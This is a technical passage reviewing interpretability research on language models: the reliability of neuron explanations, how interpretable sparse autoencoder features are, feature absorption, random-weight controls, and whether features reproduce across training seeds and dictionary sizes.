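A high score can also be misleading. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" covers every case when the feature fires, but also many when it doesn't. EleutherAI says simulation scoring favours broad explanations like this one.

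*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical neuron that fires only on "2000" but is explained as firing on "the years 2000 and 2001". The explanation is tested on five of the passages that activate the neuron most strongly and five random ones. The error affects the score only if "2001" appears in one of the random passages. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of this is about 0.5%. The explanation will therefore nearly always get a perfect score, even though it is wrong about one of the two years it names.

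To catch such errors, they had a language model list words and phrases that fit each explanation, put these into sentences, and checked whether the neuron fired. They also collected text on which the neuron did fire and checked whether the explanation covered it. They did this for 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the cases that fit its explanation, and the explanation covered 50% of the cases in which the neuron fired. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Within this group, explanations with higher scores were not more accurate.

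More recent work gives a neuron several explanations instead of one. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) breaks a neuron's activations into simple components, groups these into distinct meanings, and revises the explanation of each meaning by checking it against the neuron's activations. These explanations correlate much better with the activations than explanations written in a single pass. Some improvement is to be expected, because a longer description has more room to fit the data. The method also can't find meanings missing from the text it uses.

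### Whether the model uses what the neuron detects

Two neurons with the same firing pattern can have different downstream effects. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might cause later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences.

We can learn more about a neuron by multiplying its output weights by the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons that fire on punctuation at the end of a sentence. These neurons make most capitalised tokens more likely and most lowercase ones less likely. They also raise the logits of a few lowercase tokens, such as "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that they also help the model write web addresses. But this calculation shows only a neuron's direct effect on the output, not its effect through later layers.

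Huang and colleagues tested the effects of neurons with well-scored explanations by swapping activations between inputs. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after Y is" with the following year. If a neuron carries the year, copying its activation from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another should change the answer to match the first prompt. Huang and colleagues found no evidence in these tests that the neurons carried the concepts in their explanations. The neurons may still have a role, because if several of them carry the year together, changing one may not be enough to change the answer.

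### Strong and weak activations

Interpreting a neuron from its top passages also assumes that the neuron means the same thing at every activation strength. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with datasets that sort texts into classes, such as news articles about world affairs, sports, business and technology. A neuron's activations within a class roughly followed a bell curve. In the neurons that responded most strongly, the curves for different classes had different averages and overlapped little. The curves overlapped heavily in GPT-2's early layers and began to separate around layers 5 and 6.

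In one Llama neuron, articles with activations near the average for technology were about chips and processors. Those at the upper end mixed technology with business, such as the pricing of Wi-Fi subscriptions, while some at the lower end were about marathon runners or overseas ballots. So the articles in a class that activated the neuron most strongly weren't the most typical ones, and someone who read only the strongest examples might have labelled the neuron "business".

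Haider and colleagues assign each class a range of activations on a neuron, from μ − τσ to μ + τσ, where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for that class and τ sets the width. To suppress one class, they mask the neuron only when its activation falls in that class's range. Suppose technology articles average 2 on some neuron and business articles average 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. With τ = 1, the technology range contains 68% of the technology articles and 16% of the business articles. If business articles averaged 1 instead, it would contain 48% of them. In their experiments, this method reduced unwanted effects on other classes by up to 25 percentage points compared with masking the neuron completely. Part of that reduction may come from intervening on fewer inputs.

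A neuron could produce these results without holding a separate concept in each range. If it tracked a single graded property, such as how commercial a text is, its average activation would also be higher for business than for sports. The neurons here are coordinates of the hidden state passed between layers, and the concepts are labels for the texts in one dataset. A range fitted to news articles might not work on other text, for the same reason that BERT's labels didn't carry over.

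*Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025), which sorts tokens into categories instead of labeling whole texts, found less separation. A neuron's categories overlapped across its range of activations, and the tokens became more uniform with stronger activation. If this is typical, the passages that activate a neuron most strongly make it look more consistent than it is.

### The case for neurons as units

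Recent work has found neurons more useful than these results suggest. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, which are small sets of units that together produce a behaviour. They argue that earlier comparisons often used the wrong neurons, taking the coordinates of an MLP's output, where nothing in the architecture favours one set of axes over another. When they instead used the coordinates of the MLP's hidden layer, just after the nonlinearity, the circuits were about a hundred times smaller.

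Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should do the opposite. They scored each neuron by

Δv · ∂m/∂v

where Δv is the difference in the neuron's activation between the two sentences, and m is the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. The method calculates the slope ∂m/∂v after replacing the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations that fit the input in question. They kept the neurons with the highest scores and set all the others to their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, and setting those 200 to their averages instead removed nearly all of it. This is about as few units as a circuit of sparse features needs.

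They then traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Out of 257 neurons with high scores, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model named the capitals of other states. Scaling the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions about state capitals.

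Huang and colleagues had found no such effects, but they chose neurons whose explanations had scored well, while Arora and colleagues chose neurons that were likely to affect the answer. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Do we need sparsity afterall*, reports a similar pattern in Google's Gemma-2-2B. Neurons with a high product of activation and slope could look polysemantic on a single prompt but become interpretable when the researcher compared their activations across slightly different prompts.

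The neurons in a small circuit don't have to be monosemantic. In the Dallas example, one neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'". Such neurons can work reliably in questions about state capitals because the other inputs that activate them rarely appear there. The 50 questions were similar in form, as were the sentences in each agreement task, so these experiments don't test whether a neuron has the same effect in other kinds of text.

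Neurons may also overlap with the learned features meant to replace them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studies transcoders, which are wider, sparser networks that approximate an MLP layer, and concludes that many of their features are "neurons in disguise". But it also notes that learned features score as more interpretable than individual neurons on standard tests.

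## Reading sparse features from the text that activates them

Sparse features generally seem easier to interpret than neurons when researchers read the text that activates them. But a feature with a clear label can still fail to activate on text that fits the label, and some common tests of labels are too easy to pass.

### The first comparison with neurons

Bricken and colleagues compared sparse features with neurons in a one-layer transformer. Their main dictionary had 4,096 features, but they set aside 460 that never or almost never fired. To avoid judging units only by their strongest examples, they divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. One team member then scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons in a blind test.

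A score above 8 meant, roughly, that a unit was quite interpretable. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which meant that the annotator couldn't guess what the neuron represented.

This was one person's judgement of a small sample, but automated tests gave a similar result. In simulation scoring with Claude, Anthropic's language model, explanations of features did much better than explanations of neurons. Claude also used each explanation to judge which next tokens the feature or neuron makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The typical feature explanation was still far from complete.

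### One feature in detail

Bricken and colleagues chose a few features to study closely, including one for Arabic script, partly because these features were easy to check. Arabic has its own block of characters, so a simple program can recognise it, whereas no simple program can recognise text about fantasy games.

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share rises with the strength of the activation, from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% above an activation of 5. Even 25% is about 190 times the share in the training data, so a weak activation is evidence of Arabic script, but not enough to conclude that the token is Arabic.

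Weak activations might be less specific because the SAE has learned a direction at a slight angle to the right one, a possibility that Bricken and colleagues raise for features in general. Suppose a feature's encoder adds 1 to its score for each unit of Arabic and 0.2 for each unit of Hebrew. Arabic with a strength of 6 then gives an activation of 6, and equally strong Hebrew gives 1.2, so Hebrew would appear only among the weak activations. Bricken and colleagues consider the strong activations more important, since a feature's effect on the logits in a one-layer model is roughly proportional to its activation.

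The label "Arabic script" correctly describes nearly all the text that activates the feature strongly, but the feature also misses some Arabic. In a random sample, it didn't fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and in each case another Arabic feature fired instead. Some Arabic characters take two tokens, and the feature typically fires only on the second, while yet another feature fires on the first.

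Bricken and colleagues searched the 20 text examples that most activated each neuron and found Arabic in only one example, from a single neuron.

### Words with more than one meaning

In a larger dictionary for the same model, more than a hundred features respond mainly to the word "the", each in different contexts. Sparse features can therefore separate uses of a single token. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sparse features also separate the meanings of an ambiguous word.

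One study used 1,112 sentence pairs from Word-in-Context, a dataset in which both sentences of a pair contain the same word. The word has the same meaning in half the pairs and different meanings in the other half. For example, "space" means one thing in a sentence about astronauts and another in a sentence about the space between someone's teeth. For each sentence, the study identified the sparse feature that fired most strongly on the word. If every feature stood for one meaning, the two sentences would share a top feature when the word has the same meaning in both and have different top features when it doesn't.

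They scored several published SAEs this way. The last row of the table shows the score an SAE would get if its top feature never changed.

| SAE trained on | Same meaning, same top feature | Different meanings, different top features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 94% | 38% | 66% |
| Pythia-70M | 72% | 32% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74% | 30% | 52% |
| (top feature never changes) | 100% | 0% | 50% |

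Even in the best of these SAEs, the top feature stayed the same in 62% of the pairs in which the meaning changed. The other two did only slightly better than the last row of the table. The SAEs come from different layers and have different settings, so the table doesn't show which language model has the cleaner features.

A low score does not necessarily mean that the features are polysemantic. A feature that detects the word "space" in any sense would fail the test, but it could still count as monosemantic, like the unit that fires on every "bank". The test can also penalise a dictionary for being too fine-grained. Word-in-Context counts an open space in the jungle and the space between someone's teeth as the same meaning, so an SAE with one feature for clearings and another for narrow gaps would lose points. Minegishi and colleagues also acknowledge that the feature that fires most strongly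 may have nothing to do with the word's meaning.

They also trained their own SAEs on GPT-2 Small, by default on text from Word-in-Context itself. Larger dictionaries improved accuracy up to a point. In layer 4, it rose from 60% with 6,144 features to 67% with 49,152, then fell to 66% with 98,304.

The type of SAE mattered more. ReLU SAEs had the highest F1 score in layer 4, at 0.76. TopK SAEs scored between 0.62 and 0.66, and JumpReLU SAEs, which set every strength below a threshold to zero, scored 0.66 or 0.67. An SAE whose top feature never changed would score 0.67, because F1 ignores how many pairs the SAE correctly tells apart. One JumpReLU SAE was very close to this, with the same top feature in 99.5% of the pairs with the same meaning and in nearly all the others.

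Minegishi and colleagues conclude that SAEs designed for a better balance of sparsity and reconstruction don't necessarily separate meanings better. But the SAEs they compared also differed in sparsity. On average, 531 features were active in the ReLU SAE and more than 700 in the JumpReLU ones, while the TopK SAEs allowed 96 to 384. GPT-2 Small's activations have only 768 dimensions, so most of these SAEs were barely sparse, and the ranking might change at the sparsity that researchers normally use.

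From about the sixth of the model's 12 layers onwards, the top feature changed more often when the meaning did. This could mean that deeper layers separate meanings better, as Minegishi and colleagues interpret it, or that the top feature becomes less consistent. An SAE that chose its top feature at random would get an almost perfect score on this measure. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Between layers 4 and 6, the rate at which the ReLU SAE kept the same feature for the same meaning fell from 90% to 81%, and accuracy was lower in layer 6 for every dictionary size except the largest.

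### Feature absorption

The gaps in the Arabic feature, where a second feature fired instead, resemble a more general problem that Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call feature absorption. Their paper, *A is for Absorption*, describes a sparse feature in Gemma-2-2B that appears to mean "starts with S". It fires on most tokens that begin with S but not on "short", where a narrower feature for that word fires instead. The narrower feature's decoder direction includes some of the direction for "starts with S", so it has absorbed part of the broad feature.

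The sparsity penalty rewards an SAE for doing this. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a vector s and the word "short" by a vector t, both of length one and perpendicular to each other. Most words that start with S then have the activation s, while "short" has s + t. The SAE has two features to work with:

| Token | Activation | Strengths with decoder directions s and t | Strengths with decoder directions s and (s + t)/√2 |
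|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | s | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| "short" | s + t | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both activations perfectly, but the strengths for "short" add up to 2 in the first and 1.41 in the second, so the second has the lower penalty. The encoder can produce the second dictionary's strengths by scoring the first feature as h·(s − t) and the second as √2 h·t. The first feature's score is then 1 on "sun" and 0 on "short".

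The first feature has the same decoder direction in both dictionaries and differs only in when it fires, so a researcher who compared decoder directions would find a perfect "starts with S" feature in each. Training a TopK SAE also favors absorption, because using one feature for "short" instead of two lets another feature be active.

Absorption doesn't worsen reconstruction here because "short" always starts with S. If t sometimes occurred without s, the combined direction would add an s that wasn't there. Chanin and colleagues checked this with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four units. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the broader feature into the narrower one, as in the table. So absorption can occur without superposition and, unlike the merging that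 Mencattini and colleagues described, without a shortage of units.

In Gemma-2-2B, the decoder direction of the "short" feature has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main feature's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. When Chanin and colleagues prompted the model for the first letter of "short", removing this feature had by far the largest effect of any feature. The effect disappeared if they first removed the probe's direction from the feature, so the model was using the absorbed part to identify the letter.

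They then looked for absorption for each letter of the alphabet by finding tokens that a probe classified correctly but that activated none of that letter's main features. They counted a case as absorption if one other feature had a much larger effect on the model's answer than the rest and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and also in TopK SAEs they trained themselves. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it.

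These counts are probably too low because they leave out cases where the main feature fires weakly or several features share the absorbed part. Rates for other concepts could also be quite different, since spelling is an unusually tidy hierarchy in which every word has exactly one first letter.

Researchers can easily miss absorption when they label features. The passages that activate the "starts with S" feature nearly all support its label, and they don't reveal that it fails to fire on "short". Randomly chosen passages that don't activate the feature will rarely contain "short" either. To find the words the feature misses, a researcher has to start with words that begin with S and check whether it fires on each. Chanin and colleagues did this for SAEs with many settings, and none matched the probe. Features in the sparser SAEs tended to be right when they fired but missed many words, while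 those in the denser SAEs tended to miss fewer words but fire wrongly more often.

Absorption also makes a label depend on the rest of the dictionary. "Starts with S" has an exception for "short" only because this SAE has a separate feature for "short". An SAE with different narrow features would have different exceptions.

### Features that fire together

With absorption, a narrower feature fires in place of a broad one. Several features can also fire on the same token, and it can be hard to tell what one contributes without looking at the others. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom searched for such groups in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They measured how often two features occur together by dividing the number of tokens on which both fire by the number on which at least one fires. They then dropped the weak links between features, which left most features on their own and the rest in clusters.

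One cluster in GPT-2 Small has eight features for the days of the week. Seven of them each stand for one day. The eighth fires alongside the features for different days when the token has no leading space. Language models often have separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space, so the "Friday" feature and this one together identify the token for "Friday" without the space. The eighth feature's strongest examples are mostly about Tuesday, which makes it look like a second feature for that day.

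The eighth feature's label is wrong, but the feature may still be monosemantic. The label "the name of a day without a leading space" describes its behaviour in the cluster and doesn't depend on which other features are active. A researcher probably wouldn't arrive at that label by reading the feature's strongest examples. Clarke and colleagues found similar features that distinguish British from American spelling and "German" from "Germans".

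In other clusters, the separate labels are enough. The features in one Gemma-2-2B cluster fire on the word "of" in phrases about quantity, and they include one for "some of" and another for "all of". Both fire on intermediate phrases, but the "some of" feature fires more strongly on "many of" and the "all of" feature on "almost all of", as their labels suggest. Describing either feature as only on or off would omit this difference in strength.

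Features can also fire together when a word is ambiguous. GPT-2 Small has one feature for "how" in questions and another for "how" as a matter of degree, as in "how difficult this issue is". Both fire on "how I train you", which could begin a question or be part of a statement. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model may be uncertain between the two readings. If so, two features can be active without both properties being present, and each feature keeps its own meaning even though the word is ambiguous.

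They conclude that most features in these clusters can still be interpreted individually, with the extra Tuesday feature as the main exception. They found the clusters partly by looking for interpretable ones, so we can't tell from their examples how common each kind is. They also found that clusters became smaller and less common in wider SAEs. Absorption becomes more common as SAEs get wider, so changing the dictionary size alone can't solve both problems.

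### Controls with random weights

A clean label may also reflect the text more than the model. To check this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their transformer, which destroyed what the model had learned, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of its features fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others, which the researchers couldn't interpret convincingly, fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of a recognisable kind of text, such as computer code. They concluded that the trained model's activations have a richer structure than the text alone would produce.

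Even with this control, a clean label can still be meaningless, because a feature that fires on one token is easy to describe in a model that has learned nothing. A feature provides evidence about the trained model only if it responds to something more abstract than a token, as the feature for Arabic script does.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the SAE instead of the language model. They started with artificial data, for which they knew the true features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, combined about 20 of them to make each activation, and trained SAEs with 3,200 features. In the more realistic version, where some directions were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. Yet the TopK SAE recovered only 43% of the directions, and the other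 three types recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. As in Cui and colleagues' small example, an SAE could reconstruct activations well without finding the right features.

When all the directions were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE, which limits the number of active features across a whole batch of tokens instead of for each token, recovered three out of 3,200. These data may be harder than real activations in one respect, since they have one active feature for every five dimensions, while the main SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B had about one for every 14.

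One experiment on Gemma-2-2B compared normal SAEs with three restricted versions. The first had random decoder directions that stayed fixed during training. The second had fixed random encoder directions, so training could adjust only each feature's threshold and decoder. In the third, called "soft-frozen", decoder directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

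The soft-frozen version did nearly as well as normal SAEs, accounting for 79% of the variance compared with their 85%. To test the labels, GPT-4o mini described 200 features from each SAE and then used the descriptions to predict which passages would activate each feature. Its accuracy was 88% for the soft-frozen features and 90% for the normal ones, against 50% for guessing.

However, a soft-frozen SAE isn't close to random. Its encoder trains freely, and the encoder determines when features fire, which is what these labels describe. Its decoder directions can also turn a long way. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. Under the 0.8 limit, a direction can still turn far enough to reach a similarity of about 0.6 with any direction that training favours. So these features could capture a good deal about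 the model.

The fully frozen versions are a better test, and they did worse. They explained 58% of the variance with a frozen decoder and 60% with a frozen encoder. Freezing the encoder fixes the direction that each feature responds to, and only about 30% of the features in that version had descriptions that were more than 70% accurate. This gap doesn't show in the comparison with the soft-frozen version. But the result also means that a fair number of random directions have good labels, much as random directions in BERT seemed to have clear themes.

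The scoring method probably contributed to this. Half of the test passages activated the feature, and the other half were random passages that didn't, so a description that was much too broad, like the one that named both 2000 and 2001, could still score well.

Korznikov and colleagues also measured how well the best feature identified a concept, such as a news topic or a programming language. In one comparison, it was right 70% of the time both in a normal SAE and in one with a frozen decoder, and 65% with a frozen encoder. They explain this partly by the size of the dictionary, since with 73,728 features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

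One way to account for such chance matches is to compare each feature with an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection to the concept. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied this test to 512 highly active features in Pythia-70M, with the sentiment of film reviews as the concept, and 129 passed. The other 383 may still represent something unrelated to sentiment.

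Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the standard tests, not of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in general. They suggest that anyone proposing a new type of SAE should show that it clearly outperforms versions with frozen random parts.

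## Retraining the sparse autoencoder with a new seed or size

Even an accurate label for a sparse feature describes only one unit in one dictionary. If a researcher trains a second SAE on the same activations, many of its features may differ from those of the first. Published estimates of the share of features that reappear range from under 2% to over 90%. Much of this spread comes from differences in how researchers define a match and how they train their SAEs.

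### Matching rules

Because an SAE's features have no fixed order, researchers usually compare two runs by calculating the cosine similarity between decoder directions and then applying one of two rules. Best-match pairs each feature with the most similar one in the other dictionary, so several features can have the same partner. One-to-one matching gives every feature a partner of its own and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity, which a standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm can find. (Researchers also use these rules to compare checkpoints.)

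EleutherAI needed eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory to match two dictionaries of 131,000 features one-to-one. For dictionaries of equal size, the choice of matching rule makes little difference. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried both rules, the two sets of matched features overlapped by 98%.

A pair of features usually counts as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which is far above chance. In a space of 768 dimensions, the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given one typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.14. EleutherAI chose 0.7 because it excluded over 99% of the features whose encoder and decoder directions matched them to different partners.

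But 0.7 is also a loose standard, since it allows an angle of almost 46 degrees. Suppose two features fire on the same tokens with the same strengths, and their decoder directions have cosine similarity c. The squared length of the difference between the vectors they add is 2 − 2c times the squared length of either vector. At c = 0.7 that factor is 0.6, so two features counted as matching can still add quite different vectors to the reconstruction.

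### How many features come back

The best-known result comes from Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They matched features one-to-one twice, first by decoder direction and then by encoder direction. A feature counted as shared only if both matchings paired it with the same feature and both cosines were at least 0.7. Their SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. An earlier post by EleutherAI, where both researchers work, reported 53% for SAEs of the same size on the same Pythia layer, so figures from a single pair of training runs may be quite imprecise.

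The share of features found in only one SAE falls slowly as more SAEs are trained. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Paulo and Belrose fitted a curve to this decline, and the fit was much better when they assumed that the share levels off above zero.

Some of the unmatched features had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 in a test of how well descriptions predict where features fire. The feature it was paired with in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on short groups of characters inside longer words. So a researcher who trains a single SAE will miss some interpretable features that another seed would have found.

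Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They report a consistency of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. Their score is

(1/n) Σ |cos(d_i, d′_π(i))|

where d_i is a decoder direction in one SAE, d′_π(i) is its partner in the other under one-to-one matching, and n is the number of features.

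This is an average similarity, whereas Paulo and Belrose report the share of features above a threshold of 0.7. If half the pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the other half 0.65, the average would be 0.80, but only half the features would match. Song and colleagues also found that 83% of the pairs from two runs had a cosine above 0.58. Together with the average, this puts the share above 0.7 between roughly half and 83%.

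Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2's residual stream, again changing only the starting weights. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of them, so on average about 75% of the features in one SAE have a match in another.

| Study | Activations | Features | Measure | Result |
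|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | 131,000 | Share with encoder and decoder cosines of at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP | 32,768 | Same | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream | 16,384 | Average decoder cosine | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Share with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | 75% |

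Several differences in set-up tend to widen the gap between the lower and higher figures. The lower figures come from larger dictionaries, and Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow. They also required the encoder directions to match. Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency for each type of SAE, so 0.80 is what tuning can achieve rather than what a researcher would get from default settings. No study has varied these factors one at a time across all the set-ups in the table, so we can't say how much of the gap each explains.

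### What the unstable features are like

An average reappearance rate of 75% could mean that every feature reappears in 75% of the other runs, or that three quarters of the features always reappear and the rest never do. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. In their main set-up, 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable. The remaining 38% must reappear in about 60% of the other runs, on average, for the overall rate to be 75%.

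Unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to surface details. Automatic descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features. Descriptions of stable features more often mentioned phrases, grammatical roles and broader topics. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone.

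Gerasimov and colleagues then tested how much stable and unstable features matter by setting some features' strengths to zero. They measured how much of the variance in the activations the SAE could still reconstruct, and how much worse the language model predicted text when given that reconstruction. Stable features fire about 2.4 times as often as unstable ones, so the researchers allowed for this by removing four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage on both measures, so unstable features must contribute less each time they fire.

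These tests measure average effects over ordinary text. A feature that responds to a rare substring could matter a lot for the few tokens it fires on and still hardly change the average. The results also concern groups of features, so they don't show that any particular unstable feature is unimportant.

### The same space, divided differently

If a feature doesn't reappear, the second SAE may have missed something that the first one found. Or it may have described the same part of the activations with different directions. A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose one SAE learns the three axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns

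a = (2, 2, −1)/3, b = (2, −1, 2)/3, c = (−1, 2, 2)/3

Like the axes, these three directions have length one and are perpendicular to one another, so both sets span the same space. But the cosine between any of them and any axis is either 2/3 or −1/3. Both values are below 0.7, so no feature in either dictionary has a match.

This example ignores the fact that an SAE's strengths can't be negative. To rebuild the first axis from the second set, we would need

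(1, 0, 0) = (2/3)a + (2/3)b − (1/3)c

Without the negative term, the result is (8/9, 2/9, 2/9), with a squared error of 1/9. If the model's activations usually lie along a single axis, the first dictionary is better, and the training objective favors it.

The two dictionaries are tied for some other activations. For instance, (2, 1, 1) needs strengths of 2, 1 and 1 in the first dictionary and 5/3, 5/3 and 2/3 in the second. All the strengths are positive and each set adds up to 4, so even the ReLU version's penalty is the same. If each SAE also has the three opposite directions, either set of six features can rebuild any activation with at most three active. If the activations are also spread evenly in every direction, the average penalty is the same for both sets. The highest cosine similarity between a feature in one set and a feature in the other is still 2/3.

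Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2 using effective rank, which measures how many dimensions a set of vectors really fills. Unstable features had an effective rank of about 59% to 65% of the full dimension, compared with about 80% for stable ones. But there are about five times as many stable features, and a larger set of vectors tends to spread more evenly through a space, which could account for part of the difference.

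The comparison between seeds is stronger evidence. The researchers took the main directions along which one SAE's unstable features vary and measured how well these described another SAE's unstable features. The first SAE's directions did this almost as well as the second SAE's own main directions. So unstable features from different runs lie in much the same region, even though few individual features match. That region covers more than half of the available dimensions.

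Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether shared subspaces can produce instability by building artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. TopK SAEs with different seeds recovered the first 80 almost perfectly. Features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, even though the SAEs consistently found the plane itself. This shows that a shared subspace is enough to cause instability, but they acknowledge that it doesn't show that shared subspaces explain every unstable feature in a real model.

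Curved concepts are a plausible source of such ties. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) argues that a concept with several dimensions can have more than one valid set of SAE features, so we should expect SAEs trained with different seeds to divide it differently. For example, a model might represent the time of year as a position on a circle. One SAE might cover the circle with four features that peak at the start of January, April, July and October. Another might use four that peak six weeks later, and neither set would be more correct than the other.

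The usual threshold works poorly here because the result depends on how finely the SAEs divide the circle, even when the model represents the year in the same way. Six weeks is an eighth of the circle, or 45 degrees, so the best cosine is 0.71 and all four features count as matches despite peaking at different times. If each SAE used only three features, the two sets could be two months apart, with a best cosine of 0.5, and none would match.

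### Sparsity, crowding and training data

The number of features that can fire on one token has a large effect on stability. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with three seeds on Pythia-70M and called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other runs. With up to 64 active features per token, 64% were stable. The share fell to 56% with 128 active features and to 3.4% with 256.

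Many features in the last group never fired, and only about 16% of those that did were stable. This is likely because the activations have 512 dimensions, and 256 active features can add up to the same activation in many ways. Paulo and Belrose also found that stability falls as the limit rises, as did Gerasimov and colleagues.

Lim and colleagues then tried to predict stability from a single run, which would avoid the need to train several SAEs. The best single predictor was crowding, the average cosine between a feature's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given a random pair of one stable and one unstable feature, crowding ranks them correctly about 82% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency and 87% for a combination of six statistics.

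Crowded features were more stable than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, since a crowded region seems to leave more room for different choices of direction. Crowded features may pass the threshold by matching a neighbour instead of their true counterpart. Lim and colleagues tested this by comparing when matched features fire. The typical correlation between a stable feature and its match was 0.90, but it was close to zero for the second-best match, so the matches seem to be genuine. This doesn't conflict with the shared-subspace account of unstable features, because the test covered only stable ones.

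The type of SAE also matters, but studies disagree on this point. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK ones, and earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found over 90% of features in common. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, 81% of features were stable in a ReLU SAE and 52% in a TopK SAE of similar sparsity. However, the ReLU SAE had a worse reconstruction, explaining 83% of the variance compared with 89% for the TopK SAE.

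Song and colleagues found the reverse. TopK SAEs were the most consistent, and ReLU SAEs were less so. Their ReLU dictionaries contained many rarely firing features, whose low similarity reduced the average. Gerasimov and colleagues used an extra loss term that trains inactive features. How each study dealt with rare features may explain part of the disagreement.

More training makes features more reproducible, though with limits. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that met Paulo and Belrose's strict standard rose as follows:

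| Training tokens | Features that match the reference |
|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% |
| 25 million | 17% |
| 50 million | 29% |

The SAEs trained on 25 and 50 million tokens already reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference. An SAE can therefore seem fully trained by the usual measures while most of its features are still changing.

These runs may also have been easier to match than runs with different seeds. Ghosh and colleagues list three example pairs from a ReLU SAE, and in two of them the feature has the same index in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless the runs began from the same random weights.

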